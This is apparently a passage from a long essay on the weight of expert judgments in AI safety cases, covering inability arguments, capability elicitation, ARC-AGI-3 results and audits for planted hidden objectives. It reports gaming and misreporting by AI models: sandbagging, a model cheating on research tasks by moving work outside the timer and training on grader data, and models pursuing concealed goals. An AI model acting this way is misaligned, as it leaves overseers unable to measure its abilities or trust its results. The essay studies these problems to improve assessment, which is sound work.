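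The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that testers notice every failure, and that one result doesn't affect the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if successes and failures might come in runs, a long series of successes can eventually lower an assessor's confidence when that confidence was too low to begin with. In some cases a perfect record supports less confidence than a record with a few failures, possibly because isolated failures are evidence that results don't come in long runs. An AI model that recognises tests could produce a long run of successes that ends when the model is released.

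### Caution that backfires

An assumption that looks cautious can make the final answer too optimistic. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an assessor is certain that new software is at least as reliable as the old and, to be cautious, assumes that it is no better. After successful tests, this assumption can lead the assessor to underestimate the probability of failure.

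Suppose the old program is equally likely to fail once in 10 demands or once in 1,000, and the new one has passed 50 tests. If the assessor gives the new program the same two possible failure rates, the tests almost rule out 1 in 10, and the overall probability of failure is about 0.15 percent. But the new program may have improved the worse rate to 1 in 100. At that rate, it would have a 61 percent chance of passing all 50 tests, so the tests don't rule the rate out, and the overall probability of failure is 0.45 percent. The assessor's more pessimistic assumption gives a lower probability of failure because the tests rule out 1 in 10 more easily than 1 in 100.

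Restarting the count of successful tests after software fails and is repaired can cause a similar problem, even though ignoring the earlier successes may seem cautious. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume the repair made no difference. In one of its examples, using a standard set of starting beliefs, software needs 4,602 successes in a row to support a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 demands. With one failure on the record, it needs 9,229 demands in total. If the failure came on the 100th demand, restarting would require only 4,602 more demands, instead of 9,129.

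Whether an assumption is cautious therefore depends on the question and on later evidence, so an assessor can't make a whole safety case cautious just by choosing a pessimistic number at every step.

### Limits on the system and padding on a guess

Some bounds avoid much of this trouble because they follow from a limit on the system itself, such as how much energy it contains, what it has access to or how much of a substance it holds. For instance, an AI agent that orders office supplies with a prepaid card holding £500 can't spend more than £500 with that card, however strangely it behaves. The assessor can rely on that limit without predicting the agent's behaviour, because people understand how such cards work and banks have a long record of refusing payments that exceed the balance.

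A structural bound like this keeps its weight when an expert's point estimate doesn't, because the expert can have good grounds for confidence in the limit without understanding the rest of the system. But it covers only the harm that the limit controls. The agent might also email a supplier and agree to a £50,000 contract. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the agent has no other way to spend money, and other losses couldn't exceed £50,000, the expected loss could be as high as £995 (0.99 × £500 + 0.01 × £50,000). About half of that comes from the 1 percent chance that the assessor is wrong, so the assessor should put more effort into looking for other ways the agent could spend money than into arguing about what it will buy.

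A conservative bound is an expert's guess with a margin added. An expert who has no basis for the guess usually has none for the size of the margin either, so the bound deserves little more weight than the guess. A margin deserves more weight when it comes from a record of similar errors. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* proposes using the errors in past measurements to decide how much to widen current ranges. It found that large errors can follow an exponential curve instead of the usual bell curve. An error of more than four times the reported uncertainty happens about once in 55 measurements on a simple exponential curve, compared with about once in 16,000 on a bell curve.

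A listener can tell the two kinds of bound apart by asking the expert what would have to happen for the limit to fail. For the prepaid card, the answer would be a specific event, such as the bank allowing an overdraft, and others could check whether that was possible. An expert who had padded a guess might be able to say only that the original guess was more than ten times too low.

### Experts' ranges in AI risk models

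Recent models of AI risk rely heavily on ranges that experts supply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harmful event into parts, such as the chance that an attacker completes each stage. Experts estimate how much an AI model would change each part, discuss their answers and estimate again. They follow a four-step procedure meant to reduce overconfidence.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests combining experts' risk ranges and requiring action when a chosen percentile of the combined estimate crosses a threshold. If the rule uses the 95th percentile, only 5 percent of the possibilities should be worse than the figure it relies on. But if the combined range is only 40 percent as wide as it should be, and uncertainty follows a bell curve, that figure is really about the 74th percentile. The rule would then look strict but leave out roughly the worst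 quarter of the possibilities.

Combining estimates for several stages can also hide shared errors. Suppose an attack has four stages, and experts have a 10 percent chance of underestimating the AI's effect on each by half. If these mistakes are independent, the experts will make all four only once in 10,000 times. If all four depend on the same misjudgment about the AI, the experts will make them together 10 percent of the time, and the true chance of success will then be 16 times their estimate. This matters for the 2025 methodology because the same experts estimate every part of a model.

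Better data can improve some of the estimates. Experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of recorded incidents, whereas estimates of AI's effect on biological attacks depend mainly on expert panels. But suitable experts are scarce even in cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its risk models, about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and used language models to simulate experts for the others. It calls the comparison between human and simulated estimates tentatively promising, but warns that extreme events are difficult to estimate intuitively.

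*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants questioned whether formal methods for collecting expert judgments would work for such new and technical subjects. They also found it promising that simulated experts' estimates had correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. Agreement with known answers is useful evidence, but agreement with human experts is much weaker support for an upper limit, because a simulation that copied their judgments perfectly would also copy ranges that were too narrow.

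## Does the judgment that an AI cannot do something keep its weight?

Few AI developers can say how likely their models are to cause a disaster, but many have argued that a model can't do what a disaster would require. This is an inability claim, the judgment that a system can't do a given thing even when someone tries hard to make it. A developer who can support such a claim doesn't need to predict what users will ask for or how the model will behave. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the simplest and best understood argument of its kind.

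### From a danger to a test

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explained the idea with a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, the diamond is safe wherever its owner leaves it. If the robber is an adult in jail, the diamond may be safe too, but only as long as the jail holds. An inability argument treats the AI model like the infant:

1. A red team lists the ways in which the model, or people using it, could cause a catastrophe.
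2. Trying these out would be dangerous, so the team chooses harmless "proxy tasks" that a model would have to manage if it could do the real thing.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after training on examples of how to do them.
4. The model therefore can't cause the catastrophe.

Goemans and colleagues applied this argument to cyberattacks. The developer starts with the easiest dangerous scenario, such as a technically educated person with no hacking experience using the model to find flaws in the systems that run critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are exercises in which the solver looks for a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Researchers measure how well beginners and apprentice hackers do on these tasks without the model. If beginners using the model still can't match the apprentices, the developer judges the model safe in this scenario. A model that can't help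 with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones.

Experts must use judgment at nearly every step. They help choose the scenarios, say whether the exercises resemble real attacks, and estimate the apprentices' scores if nobody has measured them. Goemans and colleagues also assume some links in the argument without support, for example that they have thought of every reason a model might do worse in a test than it could. For kinds of attack that nobody has seen before, they ask the developer to watch for them and have a plan for taking the model offline, rather than relying on the model's inability to carry them out.

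### How the argument has fared

Clymer and colleagues rated the inability argument strong and ready to use, but thought it would stop working as models improved. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet. Buhl and colleagues also based their example safety case on an inability argument, but did not claim it would be sound, even for near-term systems.

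In cybersecurity, the argument that the strongest models couldn't do harm lasted less than two years. Anthropic reported that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and the company withheld it from general release. In June Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public with filters that block risky requests or pass them to a weaker model (Anthropic, 2026). The company had stopped arguing that the model couldn't do harm and now argued that its restrictions would hold.

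### What "cannot" covers

A claim that an AI cannot do something covers every prompt, tool, and amount of computing time, as well as every improvement people make while the model is in use. A single success refutes it, and failed attempts support it only to the extent that they were good attempts.

The number of attempts matters. If a model has failed a task 300 times in a row, the 3/*n* rule shows only that its success rate is probably below 1 percent. Even if an attacker's methods are no better than the testers', an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts and can tell when one has worked might still succeed up to 100 times.

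Better methods can matter far more than extra attempts. Capability elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, using prompts, tools, training or computing time. In the most demanding version Goemans and colleagues describe, testers keep trying new prompts, tools and training examples until more work brings little improvement, and they follow what other people achieve with similar models. They can still miss a capability, because a government might have better training data than they do, or the model might be able to do the task in a way the examples don't show.

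A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. By November 2026, Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* listed sandbagging among the things users of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about.

Ordinary mistakes can hide an ability just as well. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of working memory, even when they could handle a million. It retested Opus 4.6, and its earlier conclusions still held.

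### Grounds for saying "it can't"

When an expert says that a model can't do something, a listener should ask which of these lies behind it:

- **A known limit.** A model on a computer with no network connection can't send an email, however capable it is. As with the prepaid card, the expert needs to understand the limit but not the model.
- **Failed attempts.** Skilled people tried hard to make the model do it, and it failed.
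- **A lack of ideas.** The expert can't see how the model could succeed.

A known limit is usually the best of these grounds, but it often comes from the computer the model runs on rather than from the model itself. If a model can't reach the internet only because its computer is offline, anyone who steals the model's files can run them on a machine that has a connection. Somebody also has to check that the limit is real, since Anthropic's models had internet access during tests when nobody had meant them to.

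A lack of ideas is much weaker evidence, even when the expert is brilliant. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus and understood it as well as anyone. He was also right about the existing method of firing particles at atoms, because so few hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they released.

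The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech and soon thought of a different method, a reaction that could keep itself going if a nucleus gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. In late 1938, scientists discovered that uranium nuclei could split. They achieved a chain reaction in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark.

Rutherford's mistake was similar to Kelvin's in estimating the age of the Earth. Both men reasoned well from a list of processes that was missing the important one. Understanding a mechanism can show that one method will fail, but ruling out every method takes a principle that covers them all. The conservation of energy is such a principle for perpetual motion machines, but nobody has a comparable one for what a large AI model can learn to do.

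The writer Arthur C. Clarke turned such cases into a law. When a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, the scientist is almost certainly right, but one who says it is impossible is "very probably wrong". The law rests on a biased sample, because people retell the story of Rutherford but hardly anyone remembers the many experts who correctly told inventors that their machines wouldn't work. It is a reason to ask experts for their grounds, but not to assume the opposite of what they say.

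### Tests that models have outgrown

Anthropic meant its research tasks to rule out a dangerous ability. A model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need to speed up AI research greatly. But most of the tasks had become too easy for Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview did better still. Of the tasks for which Anthropic had set a threshold equal to 40 hours of expert work, Mythos Preview fell short only on the compiler task.

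Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer gave evidence of inability, and did not use them in its decision. Passing them didn't show that the model was dangerous, just as passing an arithmetic test doesn't make someone an engineer, though being unable to do arithmetic would rule them out. Once models pass a test of this kind, assessors need a harder one. Otherwise, the claim that a model can't do something rests on opinions that outsiders can't check, as it did for Mythos Preview.

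Test results can also make a model look more capable than it is. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic hadn't seen before in these tests. In one task it moved the work outside the timed part of the program, and in another it found the data the grader would use and trained on that data. Anthropic left those attempts out of the scores.

Anthropic based its conclusion about two later models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, on its judgment of a more capable earlier model. If the stronger model can't replace researchers, the weaker ones presumably can't either. This is reasonable if the stronger model is also better at research, but any mistake in the first judgment carries over to the others. Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model, so Anthropic had to assess it directly.

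### Can a model replace a rare specialist?

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Developing such a weapon currently takes expertise that very few people have, and a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of those people. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model might now be able to replace these specialists in a few areas, but not in most, because it was too weak at coming up with ideas and recovering from serious errors.

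Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a later version, Mythos 5.1. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to cross the threshold, but they had three complaints about it.

The verdict depended heavily on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on the chemical side. Even if 40 percent of all suitable specialists would have found the model good enough to worry about, there would be a 22 percent chance that none of three chosen at random would.

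The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in one automated biology test. People taking the test had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the price of Anthropic's public version. The reviewers estimated that the people had between 2 and 10 times the resources. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, and this one still had room to improve on the test. The reviewers suggested raising the budget or publishing how the score changes with it. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the test hasn't measured the most the model can do.

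The reviewers' last complaint was that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its evidence on these risks, although it gave outsiders an almost final version of the model to review for some other risks. The reviewers' agreement gives the verdict only limited support, because they were judging from what Anthropic had published.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how quickly evidence of a model's failures can go out of date. It consists of simple-looking games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten people tried each game and the benchmark includes only games that at least two of them completed. In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5 percent.

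The scores then rose within months. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the July figures, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives those for September. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November results, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) also notes that the perfect score needed a special setup.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
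|---|---|---|---|
| March | Four leading models | 0.1–0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July, easier public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Much of the rise came from better models, but some came from better use of the same model. The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old moves, the score nearly tripled. The model also produced only about a sixth as much text, so this setup was probably cheaper.

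In March, Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent in one version of a game with the standard setup and 97.1 percent with software that researchers at Duke had built around it. Someone who had watched the model fail a thousand times with the standard setup could still have been wrong about what it could do. The software didn't help in another game, where the model scored 0 percent both with and without it.

ARC Prize had a good reason to use a plain setup, since it wanted to test how well models handle unfamiliar problems without special help and to compare them fairly. But a safety assessor needs to know the most a model can do with help, and a low score on the plain setup doesn't measure that.

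The scoring rule also made the models look further from success than they may have been. It squares a player's efficiency, so a model that finishes every level in twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25 percent, and one that takes five times as many moves scores 4 percent. A model that needs six times as many moves scores 0, because the testers stop it at five times the baseline, but it could reach 25 percent by cutting its moves to a third.

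ARC Prize's designers were also surprised. They had expected that AI might need many more moves than a person even when it solved a game, and that this would continue to separate AI from humans. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The designers knew their benchmark better than anyone, but that knowledge didn't enable them to predict what the next models would do.

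### Margin, effort and an expiry date

A claim that an AI cannot do something can still deserve considerable weight if the model fails by a wide margin, the testers tried hard enough to get it to succeed, and the claim is limited to a stated period.

Clymer and colleagues suggest showing the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even the easy versions is further from danger than one that narrowly fails the hard one. The margin should be larger than the gain that better tools and settings have produced in similar models. Changing two settings nearly tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3, so a developer whose model gets a third of the way to a threshold can't assume the model is safely below it.

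To judge the testers' effort, a listener needs to know what they tried, how much they spent, and whether results were still improving when they stopped. It also helps to know whether they can find an ability that a model does have. A developer could test this by training a model to hide a harmless skill and seeing whether a team that doesn't know about the skill can bring it out. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts prepare a "risk case" against each safety case. That suits inability claims well, because the experts can disprove such a claim by getting the model to show the ability once.

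A claim that an AI cannot do something needs an expiry date because people keep improving a model's prompts and tools after its release. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that engineers maintain until they retire the system, and Clymer and colleagues want regulators to withdraw approval as soon as new evidence undermines the case. The claim should lapse on a fixed date, or sooner if someone gives the model new tools, trains it further or finds a much better way to use it.

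Past claims about what AI can't do could help set the date for retesting a new one. If records showed that 10 percent of the claims still standing were disproved each month (an invented figure), a new claim would have a 73 percent chance of holding for three months and a 28 percent chance of holding for a year. A developer who wanted to stay at least 90 percent sure would have to retest every month. Developers could start a record now by listing each thing they say a model can't do and noting when someone gets the model to do it. The record would miss successes that people keep secret, so it would make the claims look somewhat more reliable than they are.

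Putting an expiry date on an inability claim doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. The claim has to hold against everything people will ever try with the model, so it needs a much wider margin. A wide margin is easiest to show for weak models. The most capable models are usually the closest to crossing a threshold, and outsiders have had the least time to explore their abilities.

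## What is left of expert testimony when both grounds are missing?

An assessor with no track record and little understanding of how a model works can still tell a decision-maker useful things. Experts usually give reasons along with their level of confidence. They report their test results, point out dangers others missed, and compare systems. The decision-maker can often use this information without knowing how often the assessor is right.

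### Striking out the number

Suppose an assessor makes this statement about a new model:

> I am 95 percent sure this model is safe, because it failed all 40 of our hacking tasks, it is worse than last year's model at hiding what it does, and none of us could think of a way for it to cause serious harm. It had no internet access during the tests.

Without the claim to be 95 percent sure, four things remain:

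| What the assessor reports | What it supports | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| It failed all 40 hacking tasks | Its success rate on such tasks is probably below about 7 percent | Read the logs or run the tasks again |
| It is worse than last year's model at hiding what it does | The risk from concealment may not have grown | Give both models the same test |
| Nobody could think of a way for it to cause serious harm | Very little | See whether the team can find flaws that other people have planted |
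| It had no internet access | The results may not hold for a model that has access | Repeat the tests with access, in a controlled setting |

These four reports together don't establish safety, but they may be more useful than the original claim because the decision-maker can learn from the last one which test to run next. The listener still has to trust the assessor to report the tests honestly and carefully.

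The number may still mean something to a listener who knows how the assessor normally talks, for example one who knows that the assessor said 99 percent about each of the last five models.

### What other people can check

An expert's reasons keep their value when other people can examine them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind argued that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans to do so. It then used tests to argue that Gemini didn't have both.

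Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. DeepMind cited "expert consensus" that a model would need at least basic awareness of its situation, but the reviewers found that the cited works supported only the weaker claim that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind also cited "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, but the reviewers found little more than a short analogy with human employees.

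They also found counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. These were accidents, and DeepMind's argument was about a model that intends harm, but such a model could presumably make a similar change. The accidents show that one bad change can do enormous damage without any stealth.

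Some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case. That hardly matters here, because anyone can read the cited works or look up what happened to Knight Capital.

Engineers can also investigate a hazard that an expert has described, whatever they think of the expert. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) mentions a missile defence system whose outside reviewers found that it might launch by accident. Someone involved in the review credited the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

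An assessor can rank risks correctly even when the estimates behind the ranking are badly wrong. Suppose an assessor puts the risk from one model at 1 in 1,000 and from another at 1 in 10,000, and both figures are ten times too low. The ranking is still correct, which helps a customer choose between the models but doesn't help a regulator decide whether either is safe enough. An assessor who can't tell the models apart, however, will rank them no better than chance.

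### Are warnings worth more than reassurances?

A warning can depend much less on the speaker's reliability than a reassurance does. A tester who says that a certain message gets past a model's safeguards can send it again while a colleague watches. The claim that no message gets past them covers every message that anyone might send, so a colleague can't check it the same way.

Only warnings that somebody can demonstrate have this advantage. A bad feeling about a model is as hard to check as a good one. Some serious warnings are impossible to demonstrate safely in advance, such as a warning that a model will misbehave once it controls a power grid.

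Experts can also raise false alarms with great confidence. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging on some tests. Another team, who didn't know which two, had 160 person-hours to find them. They then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models. These are the overall probabilities of sandbagging that they gave:

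| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the assessors were right about one model out of five. They gave all three harmless models a probability above 90 percent of being harmful, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, they were right about two. Their Brier scores, for which lower is better, were 0.63 and 0.45. They would have scored 0.25 by answering 50 percent every time.

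Taylor and colleagues think the assessors probably exaggerated, because to win they had to give at least 90 percent on every sandbagging model. The result also comes from one team facing five models that other experts had designed to fool them, so we can't infer from it how often assessors are wrong in general. In an easier practice game, the team raised no false alarms about the harmless models.

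The assessors changed their minds about Cedar because they got it to do far better than in its original tests. But Baobab, which was harmless, also improved by 10 percentage points on a hard science test after similar training, and they kept suspecting it. Other people could check that each model was able to do better, though the improvement didn't by itself show that a model had been sandbagging.

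A mistaken warning may lead a company to delay a useful product and its customers to turn to a less safe rival, and people who hear many false alarms may stop listening. The evidence needed to act on a warning should therefore depend on the action. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost £1 billion, a month's delay would cost £10 million, and a quick check would cost £100,000. If the delay and the check would each prevent the loss, the delay is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 percent, and the check when it is above 0.01 percent. A vague warning from an unproven expert may justify the check without justifying the delay.

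### Finding flaws that someone planted

Since an assessor's record usually contains few known dangerous models, if any, researchers can supply some by training flaws into models on purpose.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated systems that rate models during training. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data.

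This is encouraging, but three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 20 to 99 percent. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result may not carry over to other flaws.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range. It includes 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

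The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time when it could only chat with the models, and 58 percent with the best additional tool. Average success across tools also depended on how the behaviour was planted and hidden, ranging from 51.3 percent for the easiest type of model to 22.2 percent for the hardest. The success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model, because every model had a planted behaviour.

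Agents sometimes had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour made a model grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Some agents read summaries that described this, but mistook it for a tendency to flatter the user. A decision-maker who receives only an assessor's conclusion can't catch such a mistake, so the assessor should share the observations too.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

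A good score on planted flaws is most useful if natural flaws are about as easy to find, but they may be harder. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained for narrow purposes. This training left much stronger traces in the models' internal activity than ordinary training probably would, which could make planted flaws unrealistically easy to find.

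Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven methods to give small models the same few habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but tools for reading the models' internal activity still worked much better on some models than on others. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the models' normal training, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise.

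Planting a flaw in a model can also make the flaw harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the training used to plant a flaw can damage a model's general abilities. In 19 models from the submarine study's collection, one tool recovered the planted habit more easily when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). An assessor who fails on a damaged model might therefore do better on an undamaged one.

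Sometimes the flaw barely appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its flaw in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an assessor who found nothing wrong with one of the other six might deserve some credit.

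Planted-flaw tests are better for comparing assessors than for estimating how many natural flaws an assessor would catch. A fair test would include harmless models and flaws planted by several methods, and someone would first confirm that each planted flaw appears. It could also include older models whose natural flaws were discovered only after release, as long as the assessors hadn't heard about those flaws.

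### Predictions that come due within weeks

Assessors can also build a record by making predictions before each time a company releases a model. They could write down how likely it is that outside testers will get past the model's safeguards within 30 days, or that the model will beat a certain score on a new test. Somebody else would grade the predictions.

Twenty predictions are enough to expose serious overconfidence. Suppose an assessor makes 20 independent predictions, each with 90 percent confidence. If the assessor is well calibrated, the chance of getting 15 or fewer right is only 4 percent. If the assessor is really right 70 percent of the time, it is 76 percent. Predictions about a single model are seldom independent, though, because one surprise can make several of them wrong, so it would be better to spread them over many releases.

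Bad scores would be more informative than good ones, as with Cooke's seed questions, because good scores wouldn't prove that an assessor can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

### When somebody has to decide

In their 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in one claim from a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appeared, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. This depended on seven things being true. If they are independent, being 95 percent sure of the claim requires being about 99.3 percent sure of each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

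Barrett and colleagues doubt that experts could justify such high figures, especially for predictions about the future. The method also makes a thorough argument look worse than a careless one, because each additional explicit step lowers the total. They conclude that the numbers are better for comparisons. In their illustrative example, confidence in the claim starts at 17 percent. Resolving a doubt about detecting attacks would raise it to 25 percent, while resolving one about shutting the model down would raise it only to 20 percent, which is a reason to work on detection first.

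A decision-maker who takes this view would use experts' numbers to decide what to investigate next, and wouldn't treat the total as the probability that the model is safe. Barrett and colleagues also want people from outside the company to look for flaws in the argument. Their template for an evaluator's final statement includes the doubts the evaluator explored and the evidence that could prove the judgment wrong.

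Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks companies are unlikely to reach high assurance if extremely capable systems arrive within a few years, and that most would go ahead anyway because of competition. To see why high assurance is difficult, suppose favourable evidence has reduced the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal to 2 percent, and the company wants 0.1 percent. It needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20. If an unreliable expert would always say "safe", hearing an expert say so is strong enough evidence only for someone already at least 95 percent sure that the expert is reliable.

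Greenblatt would rather see work that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safety methods work best. For a decision-maker, this means asking before each test what would change if the result were bad, because a test whose bad result would change nothing can only make the release look better.

Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt also thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Safety engineers already use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision. This reply defends the method well, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's doubt about whether companies will have enough evidence in time.

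In 2014 Granger Morgan, a scholar of engineering and public policy, wrote that expert elicitation, the formal collection of experts' probabilities, could be valuable to policymakers but warned against treating it as a cheap substitute for research. Morgan thought it should build on the best research available, and that people should use it only when they will still know too little by the time they have to decide. Morgan also pointed out that on some subjects no experts know enough to make informed predictions. A decision-maker who follows this advice would first ask whether an experiment could answer the question in time. If a three-week trial would show whether a model can do a job, the company should run the trial before asking staff to guess.

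Someone who has spent weeks testing a model usually knows things that a decision-maker needs to hear. Many people in charge of releases would add that they have to decide by a certain date, and that informed opinion is better than none. But an opinion with a likelihood ratio of 1 is no better than none as evidence, and it can do harm if it stops people from looking further. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, people with a confident adviser were less likely to pay for feedback on whether the advice was accurate.

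The decision-maker also has options besides following or ignoring the expert. A company that can't wait for better evidence could release the model to a few hundred customers, withhold the tools that worry the assessors most, and keep the ability to withdraw the model. The company would then depend less on the assessors being right, though it would still need monitoring good enough to detect problems.
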